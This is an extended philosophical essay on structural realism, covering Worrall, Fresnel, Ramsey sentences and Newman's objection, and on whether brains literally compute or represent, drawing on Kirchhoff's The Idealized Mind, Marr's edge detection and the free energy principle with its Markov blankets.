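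## Structural realism and the objection that structure says too little

Structural realists think a model can correctly describe how things relate to one another even if it leaves out or gets wrong what those things are. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré held a similar view in the early twentieth century, and the British philosopher John Worrall revived it in 1989. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) reports that Worrall wanted "the best of both worlds". He took both Putnam's argument from success and the pessimistic induction seriously. He proposed that the abandoned theories had the structure right and that later theories kept it.

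### Fresnel's equations without the ether

Worrall's main example is the French physicist Augustin Fresnel, who worked out in the 1820s how much light a transparent surface reflects. Fresnel thought light was a vibration in the ether, which he took to be an elastic solid filling all of space. For light that passes through air and strikes glass head-on, his equations reduce to

reflected share = ((n − 1)/(n + 1))²,

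where n is the speed of light in air divided by its speed in glass. For ordinary glass n is about 1.5, so the surface reflects (0.5/2.5)², or 4 per cent, of the light.

At other angles the share depends on the direction in which the light vibrates. Let i be the angle of the incoming ray and r the angle of the ray inside the glass, both measured from the perpendicular. The reflected shares are then

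sin²(i − r)/sin²(i + r) for light vibrating parallel to the surface,

tan²(i − r)/tan²(i + r) for light vibrating at right angles to that.

If i is 60 degrees, r is about 35 degrees, and the glass reflects 17.7 per cent of the first kind of light but only 0.2 per cent of the second. Water behaves similarly, so sunglasses that block horizontal vibrations remove most of the glare from a lake.

In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell described light as a wave in electric and magnetic fields, and physicists later gave up the ether. But Fresnel's equations also follow from Maxwell's theory, with the strength of the electric field in place of the movement of the ether. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, quote Poincaré's comment that physicists now call "electric current" what they used to call "motion". He considered both terms mere "names of the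 images we substitute for the real objects", and thought the equations stayed true because they express real relations between those objects. Poincaré therefore accepted part of the universal claim, that physicists picture light through stand-ins, but he didn't think their equations were only about the stand-ins.

Fresnel's case is unusually tidy. More often, a new theory yields the old equations only as approximations. Newton's formula for momentum is mv, and Einstein's is

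mv/√(1 − v²/c²).

For the Earth, which moves round the sun at about 30 kilometres a second, the two differ by five parts in a billion. Worrall thinks this sort of continuity is enough. Michael Redhead, who also defended structural realism, was less sure, because the structure can change a great deal even where the numbers nearly agree. For example, the order in which position and momentum are multiplied affects the result in quantum theory but not in Newton's theory.

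Structure can carry over from one theory to the next even when it isn't expressed in equations. Chemists who believed in phlogiston classed burning, breathing and the conversion of metals into powdery ash as one kind of process, and smelting as its reverse. The oxygen theory kept this classification, although there is no phlogiston.

The philosopher Stathis Psillos raised the possibility that scientists keep old structures simply because they are convenient. Stemeroff (2022) concludes that structural realists need to show that the old and new theories represent the same reality. In Fresnel's case, they can point out that glass still reflects 4 per cent of the light. But people can measure this reflection, so it does not show that the equations also correctly describe the structure of anything hidden.

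### Structure as all we know, or as all there is

Worrall's structural realism is about knowledge. It allows that light has a nature beyond its structure, but holds that our theories don't tell us what that nature is. In 1998 James Ladyman proposed a stronger, ontic version, which Steven French and Don Ross also developed. It holds that structure is all there is.

Quantum physics is the main motive for the ontic version. If we toss two coins, they land differently half the time, because heads-tails and tails-heads are separate outcomes. If two photons can each be in one of two states and every arrangement is equally likely, they will be in different states only a third of the time, because swapping them doesn't produce a new arrangement. French and Ladyman infer that such particles are not individual objects that exist first and then enter into relations.

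The obvious objection is that a relation needs things to relate. For one person to be taller than another, both people must exist. Some defenders of the ontic version answer that objects exist but that there is nothing more to them than their relations to other objects.

Both versions attribute the structure to the world as well as to the model, so neither supports the substitution reading. For Worrall, a structural description may leave out the nature of light, which fits the incompleteness reading, but on the ontic version a complete description of the structure would leave out nothing.

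### Dividing structure from nature

Psillos objects that nobody can cleanly separate a thing's structure from its nature. When physicists explain what an electric field is, they describe how it pushes charges and how it changes over time. These are relations, so it is unclear what knowledge of the field's nature would add. Psillos also argues that more than equations survived the change from Fresnel's theory of light to Maxwell's. Fresnel used the conservation of energy in his derivation, and Maxwell's theory kept that principle. Some structural realists answer that the principle is structural too, but if they classify everything that survives as structure, their view becomes true by definition.

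Frigg and Votsis draw a sharper division, between a term's extension, which is the set of things it applies to, and its meaning. In an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, "has a heart" and "has a kidney" differ in meaning but apply to the same creatures. Structure is then whatever depends only on extensions. Someone who knew only the structure of "darker than" would know that if A has this relation to B, and B has it to C, then A has it to C, but not that the relation has anything to do with light.

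This answers Psillos's complaint that the division is vague, but it leaves so little in "structure" that a structural description may tell us almost nothing.

### Ramsey sentences

Many structural realists state what a theory tells us about structure by means of a device from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. They keep the theory's words for observable things and replace each theoretical term with "there is something that...". The philosopher Grover Maxwell applied this to the claim that if a radium atom decays, a suitably placed Geiger counter clicks. With "radium atom" and "decays" replaced, the claim becomes

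"There are two properties such that, if anything has both, a Geiger counter clicks."

Anyone who accepts a theory's Ramsey sentence accepts that there are properties related as the theory describes, without saying which properties they are. The Ramsey sentence has the same observable consequences as the original theory, and Worrall holds that it captures everything we learn from the theory.

Grover Maxwell's example already shows how little such a sentence can require. Nothing is both perfectly round and perfectly square, so with those two properties the condition "if anything has both" is never met, and the Ramsey sentence is true even if no Geiger counter ever clicks. The original claim is much riskier, because a single radium atom that decayed without a counter clicking would refute it.

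### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people can know only the structure of the world beyond their perceptions. If someone hears two notes of different pitch, two different stimuli must have reached their ear. From a scale of notes, we can therefore infer that the stimuli form a series, but not what they are like in themselves. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman compared this knowledge with what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description.

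Newman found the view attractive but thought it left physicists with almost no knowledge. If we know only the structure of the world, we know only that some relation gives it that structure. But a relation with that structure exists among any things, "provided there are the right number of them".

Suppose a sealed box contains three stones, A, B and C. Someone claims that some relation puts all the stones in a line of three, as "lies west of" does with Paris, Dresden and Warsaw. Since any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, here is one that does so:

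{(A, B), (A, C), (B, C)}.

It exists as soon as there are three stones, whatever they are like. With three stones there are nine ordered pairs, if we also pair each stone with itself, and therefore 2⁹, or 512, sets of pairs. If we ignore which stone is which, these amount to 104 different structures. One is the line, and another is the circle of rock, paper, scissors:

{(A, B), (B, C), (C, A)}.

The stones have all 104 structures at once, and so does any other set of three things, such as a teaspoon, the moon and the city of Brussels. We could refute the claim that some relation puts the stones in a line of three only by opening the box and finding that it doesn't contain exactly three stones. So we learn only the number of stones from the claim.

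The claim that "heavier than" puts the three stones in a line is different. It specifies the relation, so it would be false if B and C weighed the same. Newman concluded that a statement about structure is important only if it concerns a definite relation.

Newman also applied his point to atoms, comparing them to stations on the London Underground. We can describe the Underground by giving a plan of each station and then a map that shows each station as a dot. Newman suggested that "matter consists of atoms" similarly means that matter falls into groups that we can describe first one by one and then as units. He thought physicists needed evidence to settle whether it does. But if the claim were only that some relation or other groups the world in this way, anyone could have known it before Perrin's experiments, as long as there were enough things to group.

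Russell gave in almost at once. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, quote his letter to Newman, in which he called his claims that we know only structure "either false or trivial". He added that he had always assumed that physical events are continuous in space and time with our perceptions, and so had not really meant that we know only structure. Landini (2017) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that the printed letter is missing a crucial "not", so it may misrepresent how Russell saw the challenge, but Newman's argument stands either way.

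### Excluding the wrong relations

Newman anticipated the reply that {(A, B), (A, C), (B, C)} is only a list, not a real relation, and he called such relations fictitious. But banning them doesn't help much, because once the stones have names, the relation "has a name earlier in the alphabet than" also puts them in a line. That relation is not a mere list, only an unimportant one. A defender of Russell would therefore have to separate important relations from trivial ones among things we know nothing else about, and Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic feature of the world.

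David Lewis later argued that some properties and relations are natural, meaning that they mark real divisions in the world. Having a certain mass is presumably natural, unlike having a name early in the alphabet. If we consider only natural relations, we can no longer assume that one of them puts the stones in a line. Psillos objects that we can't tell which relations are natural without knowing more than structure. This objection isn't decisive, because we might know that some natural relation orders the stones without knowing which one, just as a detective can know that someone in the house is guilty without knowing who.

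*Ramsey equivalence* (2017) also questions Psillos's objection, but raises a different problem with restricting Ramsey sentences to natural properties. "Something is magnetic" and "something is not non-magnetic" make the same claim. If we treat "magnetic" and "non-magnetic" as theoretical terms, the Ramsey sentences are "there is a natural property that something has" and "there is a natural property that something lacks". In a world whose only natural property belongs to everything, the first is true and the second false. So under the restriction, equivalent theories can have Ramsey sentences that are not equivalent. We can avoid this by also admitting every property definable from the natural ones. But if the definitions may use names, we can define any collection by listing its members, and Newman's objection returns.

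Causes offer a more promising way to pick out the right relation. In *Is Structure Not Enough?* (2003), Votsis defends Russell's original view by arguing that Russell started from relations between perceptions and inferred the relations that cause them. If three notes sound successively higher, some physical relation between the stimuli makes us hear them in that order. This claim could be false, for example if the listener is hallucinating, so it isn't trivial.

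This reply works only if we know what it is for one unperceived event to cause another, and that knowledge goes beyond structure. Newman had reached the same conclusion when he allowed Russell a modified theory on which we know the structure of the world with respect to a relation we understand directly, which he called causal proximity. He added that once we admit one piece of non-structural knowledge, it is hard to say why we should not admit others. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi have proposed adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to Ramsey sentences. This also blocks Newman's argument, but the sentences then depend on our understanding of physical necessity.

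### Keeping the words for observable things

Demopoulos and Friedman found that Ramsey sentences largely fail to escape Newman's objection, even though they keep their observational terms. If a theory is consistent and all its observable consequences are true, then its Ramsey sentence is also true, provided there are the right number of things. Jeffrey Ketland later made this result precise, using the slightly stronger condition that the theory has a model that matches the observable facts.

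An invented example shows why. Suppose a doctor claims, about a disease that anyone can recognize, that everyone with the disease carries a certain germ and nobody else does. The Ramsey sentence is

"There is a property that everyone with the disease has and nobody else has."

This is bound to be true, because the people with the disease form a set, and any set will serve as the property. A rival doctor who blames an invisible vapour in the blood arrives at the same Ramsey sentence. Yet the doctors disagree about what causes the disease, which they could not do if the Ramsey sentence captured the full content of their theories.

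Structural realism was supposed to go further than constructive empiricism, which requires belief only about what is observable. But by Demopoulos and Friedman's result, the Ramsey sentence adds only a condition on how many unobservable things there are. This is a defeat for realists, though van Fraassen can accept it because he never asked anyone to believe more.

Some defenders have tried keeping more of the theory's words. Pierre Cruse points out that people can see that one brick is larger than another, and that "larger than" also applies to molecules. Melia and Saatsi would likewise keep "has mass". A Ramsey sentence can then imply that molecules are smaller than Perrin's resin grains, which is substantial information about something hidden. But Peter Ainsworth has proved that Newman's result still applies to all the terms we do replace. And we know what "smaller than" means, so this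 information about molecules isn't purely structural.

### Putting the mathematics first

French and Ladyman offered a third kind of reply, suggesting that the problem disappears if we treat theories as collections of models rather than as sentences. Ainsworth answers that Newman's argument never relied on sentences. If a theory's only claim is that one of its models matches the observable facts and is isomorphic to the world, Newman's argument still applies, because any collection with the right number of things has a set of relations that matches the model.

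David Wallace (2021) offers a more developed alternative in *Stating structural realism*. On his mathematics-first approach, the content of a physical theory is primarily its mathematical structure, together with the ways that structure represents physical systems. A language-first approach instead treats the theory as a set of sentences about objects and their properties. Wallace argues that anyone who takes the mathematics-first approach to physics is already a structural realist. Whether they should hold the epistemic or the ontic version then depends on whether they also put mathematics first in metaphysics.

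Wallace's approach has an advantage here because it includes the representational relations. Maxwell's theory assigns six numbers to each point in space, three for the electric field and three for the magnetic field. A physicist who uses it to represent the light in a room claims more than that some set of relations in the room has the same structure as the equations. Newman's argument therefore doesn't apply directly, but only because of the representation, so the approach has to explain how the representation works. *Stating Maths-First Realism* presses this question. If we need language to specify what the mathematics represents, the approach is no longer clearly different from a language-first one.

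There is also a question about which parts of the mathematics to believe. The abstract of *Mathematical Structural Realism* argues that the contribution of mathematics to scientific representation undermines any general confidence in a theory's structural claims. A simple case shows the difficulty. The time t that a stone takes to fall 20 metres satisfies

20 = ½ × 9.8 × t²,

which has two solutions, 2.02 seconds and −2.02 seconds. Physicists discard the second because t stands for the time since someone dropped the stone. They couldn't make that choice from the structure of the equation alone.

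Worrall himself replies by giving up the idea that each theoretical term refers to a separate item in the world. He suggests that a theory's mathematics may reflect reality as a whole without matching it piece by piece. Frigg and Votsis find it hard to see how this could happen without some matching of parts, and Worrall has not explained in detail how it would.

### If models give structure and nothing else

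Van Fraassen once gave a short argument for the view that science describes only structure. Scientific models are mathematical objects, and mathematics doesn't distinguish between isomorphic objects, so a scientific description can't distinguish between them either. This is a more careful version of the saying that science only gives us models.

Newman's objection is that if structural realism is strictly true, we can learn at most how many unobserved things there are. Nobody could then have discovered that matter consists of atoms or that a germ causes a disease. People have discovered such things, so either structural realism is false or "structure" has to include definite relations, such as being heavier than something or causing it. The second option is reasonable, but knowing that one unobserved thing causes another is knowing a good deal more than that some relation holds between them.

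Fresnel's equation illustrates the difference. The same formula gives the share of a wave's energy that is reflected where a rope joins a heavier one, just as one equation describes both a pendulum and an electrical circuit. Physicists can use Fresnel's equation to predict the brightness of a reflection because they know that n is a ratio of speeds of light and that the result is a share of the light. Both that knowledge and the equation survived when physicists abandoned the ether.

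## What follows for models of the brain and of cognition

Neuroscientists often say that the brain computes, that neurons send messages and that their firing represents things in the world. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argues in *The Idealized Mind* (2025) that these statements are true only of the models scientists build. In effect, he defends the substitution reading for one part of science. He accepts that neurons exist and fire, but doubts that the brain literally computes or represents anything.

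Kirchhoff is also a scientific realist. In *Intro to Michael Kirchhoff's: The Idealized Mind*, he compares the computing brain to an ideal gas. Physicists learn about real gases by studying ideal gases, which don't exist, and he thinks neuroscientists can learn about real brains in the same way by studying a model of the brain as a computer. They go wrong only if they attribute the model's idealized features to the brain, which is the map–territory fallacy.

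### Finding an edge

Kirchhoff's main example comes from the British neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that the visual system finds the edges of objects by computing a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian.

A row of six points shows how the function works. Suppose their brightness is

10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50,

so that there is an edge between the third point and the fourth. To find it, take each point's left neighbour, subtract twice the point itself and add its right neighbour, which amounts to using the weights [1, −2, 1]. The third point gives 10 − 20 + 50 = 40, and the fourth gives 10 − 100 + 50 = −40. The second and fifth both give 0. The results,

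0, 40, −40, 0,

change sign exactly where the edge is. The Laplacian does the same for a continuous image in two dimensions, with derivatives in place of differences.

This procedure is easily fooled. If a speckle raises the second value from 10 to 12, the results become −4, 42, −40 and 0, and a false edge appears between the second and third points. The Gaussian is there to prevent this. It is a bell curve, and it supplies the weights for averaging each point with its surroundings before anyone looks for edges. The whole function is

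∇²(G \* I),

where I is the brightness at each point, G the bell curve, \* the averaging and ∇² the Laplacian.

In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff finds three idealizations in the formula for the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The formula treats brightness as continuous and free of noise, it averages over an infinite area because a bell curve never quite falls to zero, and its Laplacian assumes infinite precision. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley* adds that the derivatives have to be exact. Real neurons are noisy, finite in number and limited in precision, so Kirchhoff concludes that they do not literally compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian.

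The point about noise is doubtful, because the formula can still be applied to a noisy pattern of brightness, and the Gaussian would have no purpose if the input were clean. The other idealizations are real but mostly harmless. For example, cutting the Gaussian off at five standard deviations removes less than four millionths of its total weight.

Kirchhoff applies the general argument from idealization to the brain, and the reply that worked for the pendulum works here too. "The response of these cells stays within ten per cent of the Laplacian of a Gaussian over this range of brightness" is a claim about cells, and it could be true even though no cell averages over an infinite area. Kirchhoff accepts that the computational model "may well be approximately true" but rejects the further claim that the cells compute the function.

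### Whether laptops compute

The philosopher Frances Egan, whose account of computation the book criticizes, defends that step in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*. She agrees that the model idealizes, but thinks this shows only that it is approximately true and open to revision. She adds that Kirchhoff's appeal to noise and finite precision would show that laptops don't compute either, because every physical system is noisy.

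On Egan's account, a system computes a function if we can match its physical states with the function's inputs and outputs so that the input states cause the output state. Although a calculator's circuits contain no numbers, it adds 53 and 47 because the states we match with those numbers cause it to enter the state we match with 100. A calculator with eight digits can't display the sum of 99,999,999 and 1, but it still adds over the range it can handle.

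Kirchhoff replies that this makes computing depend on interpretation. People can interpret a system in many ways, and the fact that they can interpret it as adding doesn't mean that it adds. Egan asks what else adding could consist in, since "We can't somehow force the mathematics into the world."

Kirchhoff's objection would be serious if any matching were good enough. After the event, someone could pair the successive states of a rock with the steps of a sum, but we couldn't use that pairing to work out what the rock would have done with different numbers. A working calculator that gives 100 for 53 and 47 would have given 101 for 54 and 47, because of how its circuits are connected. Egan's requirement that some states cause others therefore rules out the rock but not the calculator.

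Kirchhoff's remarks about computers are hard to reconcile with each other. He writes that no physical system can implement an idealized formal description of a computation, but denies that this means nothing computes, because a computer can approximate the Laplacian of a Gaussian to any finite precision we choose. If a computer can compute by approximating, then neurons can too, even though they can't implement infinite areas or exact derivatives. He then says that we have no evidence that neural systems compute. That may be right, but it doesn't depend on idealization, and it is a weaker claim than the book's slogan that the brain does not literally compute.

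### Modelling something and saying that it computes

Corey Maley, a philosopher at Purdue University, thinks part of the trouble is that neuroscientists pursue two projects under one name. In *Comments on The Idealized Mind*, Maley points out that astrophysicists use computers to model galaxies without supposing that galaxies compute anything. Computational neuroscientists also build models on computers, but many of them hold that the brain is itself a computing system. A good model of the brain doesn't establish that the brain computes. Engineers can model how heat spreads through a laptop, for example, even though the spreading isn't one of the laptop's computations.

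Maley also worries that Kirchhoff's argument would spread far beyond computation. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe how the voltage across a nerve fibre changes when it fires. They idealize, since they treat the voltage as changing smoothly, when it really depends on separate charged atoms crossing a membrane. Suppose they yield a voltage of 45 millivolts at some moment. Maley asks whether Kirchhoff would let us conclude that the fibre is at 45 millivolts, which is something neuroscientists can check with an electrode. Similarly, the total current in a parallel circuit is the sum of the currents in its branches:

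total current = I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ.

Adding is a mathematical operation, but it would be strange to deny that the real currents add up.

The currents in the circuit example add up, but nobody would say that the wires do arithmetic. Similarly, a plant that grows two centimetres doesn't calculate its new height. So "the response of these cells follows the Laplacian of a Gaussian" and "these cells compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian" are different claims, and the second needs more support. Egan's account as it stands may not provide that support, because the wires also have states that cause other states in the right pattern. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, accepts that more is needed. Computers can be made of almost any material, so brains might be computers, but he thinks the question remains a matter of perspective without empirical criteria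 for computing.

In 2011 the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a requirement that helps with the first claim. They hold that a model in neuroscience explains something only if its variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism responsible, and the mathematical relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. A model that merely reproduces the data describes a phenomenon without explaining it.

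One of Kaplan and Craver's examples is close to Marr's function. Many cells in the eye respond one way to light in a small central spot and the opposite way to light in the ring around it. Vision scientists model this by subtracting a wide bell curve from a narrow one, which gives nearly the same shape as the Laplacian of a Gaussian. To turn this model into an explanation, they have to find what in the eye produces the two curves and the subtraction. Anatomists have found much of it. Receptors in the centre act on the cell by a fairly direct route, while horizontal cells, which spread sideways through the retina, carry an opposing influence from the surrounding receptors.

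The statement that horizontal cells carry this opposing influence involves no infinite areas or exact derivatives. The mapping also shows where the formula needs adjusting. The six-point example gave 40 and −40, but a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. Some cells in the eye respond to a bright centre and others to a dark one, so together they can signal both signs.

### From correlation to representation

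Kirchhoff's case against neural representation is partly different. In the discussion of his introduction, he says neuroscientists see a neuron's firing rate vary with some feature of the world and conclude that the firing represents that feature. He calls this a "semantification idealization" because it turns a statistical relation into a relation of meaning.

The gap he describes is real. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, but few people would say that the tree represents its age to itself. It is less clear that idealization is to blame. The idea of a frictionless plane simplifies a real one, whereas inferring meaning from correlation adds something. That inference may be bad, but it would be equally bad if the correlation were measured perfectly and described without simplification.

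Some neuroscientists also have better evidence than correlation. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, fire when the rat is in a particular place. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported that before a rat set off for a remembered goal, these cells often fired in brief sequences that traced the path it was about to take. Because the activity stood for places where the rat was not and was related to what the rat did next, it looks much more like one thing standing in for another than tree rings do. Kirchhoff can still question whether "represent" is the right word, but he would need an argument about these cells, which the idealizations in Marr's formula don't provide.

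### Idealizations as tools

Kirchhoff is a realist who also thinks models of the brain are thoroughly idealized. To reconcile these views, he holds that idealizations are neither true nor false of their target. Drayson, in *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, observes that hardly any philosopher since the logical empiricists has denied that scientific theories are true or false, and that those who do are seldom trying to defend realism.

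Kirchhoff calls that a misreading of his position, since his denial applies only to the idealized parts of a model. In *Author’s Reply to Zoe Drayson*, he gives the example of the infinite population in the Hardy–Weinberg model. He thinks it is a mathematical tool for removing the effects of chance, not a false description of real populations. If 60 per cent of the copies of a gene are of one version, chance alone typically shifts that share by about five percentage points in a generation among 50 animals, and by half a point among 5,000. With an infinite population the shift is zero, which gives biologists a baseline without chance. Kirchhoff compares an idealization to a hammer, which is useful without being true.

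That fairly describes what the infinite population is for, but Drayson objects that biologists also have to understand it. Kirchhoff says they can use an idealization as the first half of a conditional, as in "If the population were infinite and mated at random, the shares would stay the same." Nobody could draw conclusions from this sentence without knowing what an infinite population would be. So "this population is infinite" has a meaning, and it is false of every actual population. Drayson suggests that Kirchhoff may only mean that idealizations lack truth values, in which case he could still accept that there are conditions under which they would be true.

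In reply, Kirchhoff separates a model from its application. He says that a model by itself contains no commitments about its target, but that scientists can use it to say something true. This is close to Giere's distinction between a model and a theoretical hypothesis, and it gives little support to the view that all scientific claims are about models. It also weakens Kirchhoff's case about the brain. If scientists can apply a model with an infinite population to say true things about real animals, they can presumably apply Marr's function to say true things about real eyes.

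### The free energy principle

A larger dispute of the same kind concerns the free energy principle, which the British neuroscientist Karl Friston put forward as a theory of the brain and later extended to all living things. According to the principle, anything that keeps itself in the states it needs to survive behaves as if it were minimizing a quantity called variational free energy:

free energy = surprise + error.

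Surprise measures how improbable a sensory input is for a given kind of creature. A fish on land, for example, has very surprising inputs. Error measures how far the creature's guess about the input's causes is from the best guess it could make.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) introduces this kind of inference with someone who knocks on a watermelon to find out whether it is ripe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all watermelons are ripe, and that 80 per cent of ripe ones and 20 per cent of unripe ones sound resonant. Half of all watermelons then sound resonant, so if this one does, the surprise is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. Given that sound, the probability that the watermelon is ripe is 80 per cent. For someone who still thinks it is 50 per cent, the error is 0.223, which brings the free energy to 0.916. Moving to 80 per cent removes the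 error and lowers the free energy to 0.693. So a creature that reduces its free energy by changing its guess is reasoning well from the evidence. It can also act to get less surprising inputs, as a stranded fish does by flopping back into the water.

Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, traces how the mathematics of free energy lost its connection with measurable energy as it passed from physics through machine learning to Friston. Free energy in Friston's free energy principle is therefore not a physical quantity like the energy in a battery. Andrews compares the mathematics with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which can be interpreted as being about chemicals or about fish. On this view, the principle is only the mathematics, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is true. Scientists make claims when they interpret it as being about something, such as the cortex of a particular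 animal, and they then have to test those claims like any others.

van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, raises a different confusion. Friston and his colleagues write that organisms have, or even are, models of their surroundings, and it is often unclear whether they mean models that organisms use or models that scientists use to describe organisms. Van Es recommends instrumentalism about these models. Andrews thinks that van Es makes a similar mistake, because in this literature a "generative model" is just a probability distribution over causes and sensory inputs. A brain might have states that fit such a distribution without using a model in the way an engineer uses a wooden car.

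### A hammer inside the patient

Bruineberg and colleagues concentrate on Markov blankets, which Friston uses to separate a creature from its surroundings. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced them in 1988 for reasoning about networks of causes. In a slightly modified version of one of his examples, a burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge can set off an alarm. The Markov blanket of "movement" is the set of variables we need to know for everything else in the network to become irrelevant to whether there was movement. It contains the causes of movement (burglar and cat), its effect (the alarm) and the other cause of that effect (the surge). The surge is included because, if the alarm went off without a surge, there was probably movement. If a neighbour hears the alarm and phones, the call is outside the blanket because it adds no information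 about movement once we know whether the alarm went off.

The blanket in this example is a feature of the diagram, not of the house. In 2013 Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of drifting particles, treated the eight most densely connected ones as the inside of a system, and worked out their blanket. The particles in the blanket formed something like a cell membrane. Later authors wrote as if the blanket were a real boundary that keeps an organism together. Bruineberg and colleagues call blankets in diagrams Pearl blankets and the supposed boundaries in nature Friston blankets. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't show that Friston blankets exist.

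The knee-jerk reflex shows why. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord fire and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose, when the brain sends a command to the same neurons. In a simple diagram of this, the command causes the spinal neurons to fire, and the hammer is the other cause of that firing. The hammer therefore belongs to the command's blanket, just as the power surge belongs to the blanket of "movement". But the hammer is not part of the patient's boundary, so the blanket cannot be that boundary.

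If the diagram also showed the tendon and the nerve between the hammer and the spinal cord, the hammer would no longer be part of the blanket. Since the patient is the same in both diagrams, the boundary depends on how much detail the modeller includes.

### Replies to the charge

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that critics who make this charge commit a fallacy themselves. They describe the principle as a theory of "inferences of inferences", because scientists use it to infer how a system draws inferences about its surroundings. The scientists' map therefore represents something that itself behaves like a map. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) also addresses the charge, and argues that the principle has the advantage of keeping track of how a model depends on the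 thing modelled.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the very idea of maps in the territory is confused. We can say without confusion that a photograph of an atlas is a picture of a book of maps. But the mathematics can't settle whether a particular system behaves like a map, because that depends on the system. The reply also doesn't change the point about the hammer.

Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson give another reply, a realist one, in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*. They accuse instrumentalists of inferring that models are mere tools because they are not literally true of their targets. They say that realists never required literal truth in every detail, and that a Markov blanket can approximately represent an organism's boundary without being that boundary. In a shorter piece, Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff add that models of eye movements based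 on the free energy principle work well, which they take as some evidence for realism.

The accusation is fair to anyone who argues that way, but it doesn't fit Bruineberg and colleagues very well. Their published article distinguishes the view that blankets represent real boundaries from the view that blankets are those boundaries. Their objection to the first view rests on the hammer and on the modeller's choices, and treating the blanket as an approximation answers neither point, since a blanket that includes the hammer doesn't even approximate the patient's skin. Opinions also differ on how serious the offence is. Andrews (2022), in *Making Reification Concrete*, defines reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing, and finds that the authors whom Bruineberg and colleagues criticize don't meet the definition. *The map, the territory, and the cartographer* (2022) objects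 that calling blankets mere instruments only leaves somebody else to explain how they relate to the world.

The literalist fallacy is in some tension with Kirchhoff's book. He and his co-authors quote the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who says that a brain can literally do approximate inference without calculating with probabilities. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why neurons can't literally do approximate edge detection without calculating exact derivatives.

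In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, a commentary on the book, Friston argues that at a suitable scale we can describe the activity of large groups of neurons as inference exactly, not just approximately. He compares this to the way an astronomer can describe the moon's motion exactly by treating it as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, although someone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters. In *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff answers that the description is exact only in a theoretical vacuum. He compares it to Galileo's law that a ball rolling down one side of a bowl climbs to the same height on the other, which holds only without friction.

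Neither of them is quite right about the moon, which is slightly flattened. This changes the earth's pull on it by a few parts in a billion, so even an astronomer who treats it as a sphere is not being exact. But as with the pendulum, stating the margin of error makes the claim true of the real moon. We need measurements to know whether something similar holds for neurons. Friston would have to say in advance which activity counts as a guess about which cause, and how closely the neurons should follow the best conclusion.

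### Knowledge from handling the brain

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, uses history to reach a conclusion close to Kirchhoff's. In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), she argues that brains are so complicated and changeable that neuroscientists have to simplify them, in the laboratory as well as on paper. They keep an animal still, show it one stimulus at a time and average over many trials. Their findings are a product of their interaction with the brain. Chirimuuta compares this knowledge to touch, where the hand affects what it feels, rather than to a view from a distance.

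The reflex is one of Chirimuuta's historical cases. For decades, physiologists hoped to explain behaviour as a combination of simple reflexes like the knee jerk. Yet Charles Sherrington, who did more than anyone to establish the idea, called the simple reflex "a convenient, if not a probable, fiction", because all parts of the nervous system are connected and none acts alone. Chirimuuta thinks that describing the brain as a computer may be a similar convenience. Scientists could also model a stomach computationally, and the success of such models doesn't show that either organ is a computer.

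She is right that a result can depend on the conditions that produced it. Models that predict how visual cells respond to spots and bars often do worse when the animal looks at natural scenes. That is a reason to state the conditions along with the result. The claim "These cells respond this way to bars of light in an anaesthetized cat" is narrow, but it is still about the cat.

In a 2026 symposium on the book, the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo argues for more realism than Chirimuuta allows. A realist can build on her own comparison, since people who feel an object in the dark affect it but can still find out whether it is a cup or a spoon. Neuroscientists can also compare results from electrodes, dyes and scans, much as Perrin compared different ways of counting molecules. These methods may all show that a cell responds to light in a certain spot. It is less certain that they would all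 show that the cell computes or represents, and Chirimuuta's caution has more force here.

### Whether minds could represent only in models

If Kirchhoff is right about neurons and the same conclusion applies to minds, then people's thoughts are not really about anything. "Anna is thinking of Paris" would be true only in a model that psychologists use to predict what Anna will do.

This extension looks circular. According to Giere, and to Callender and Cohen, a model stands for something only because people use it or take it to do so. A psychologist who uses a model of Anna has to have Anna in mind. If the psychologist's thought is about Anna only in some further model, somebody has to use that model, and that person's thoughts need yet another model. So the claim that representation exists only in models seems to require some representation outside models.

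Versions of this worry are well established in the philosophy of mind. John Searle argued in 1990 that nothing is a computer except relative to someone who interprets it, so computation can't explain the interpreter's own mind. In 2013 Richard Joyce discussed the threat of "fictionalist suicide" to the view that talk of mental states is a useful fiction, since engaging in a fiction itself seems to be a mental state. Friston writes in his commentary that all models, including scientific ones and the free energy principle, are parts of his own generative model. That is harmless if his brain really has such a model. It is circular if his brain has one only according to the free energy principle, because the principle would then be part of something that exists only according to that principle.

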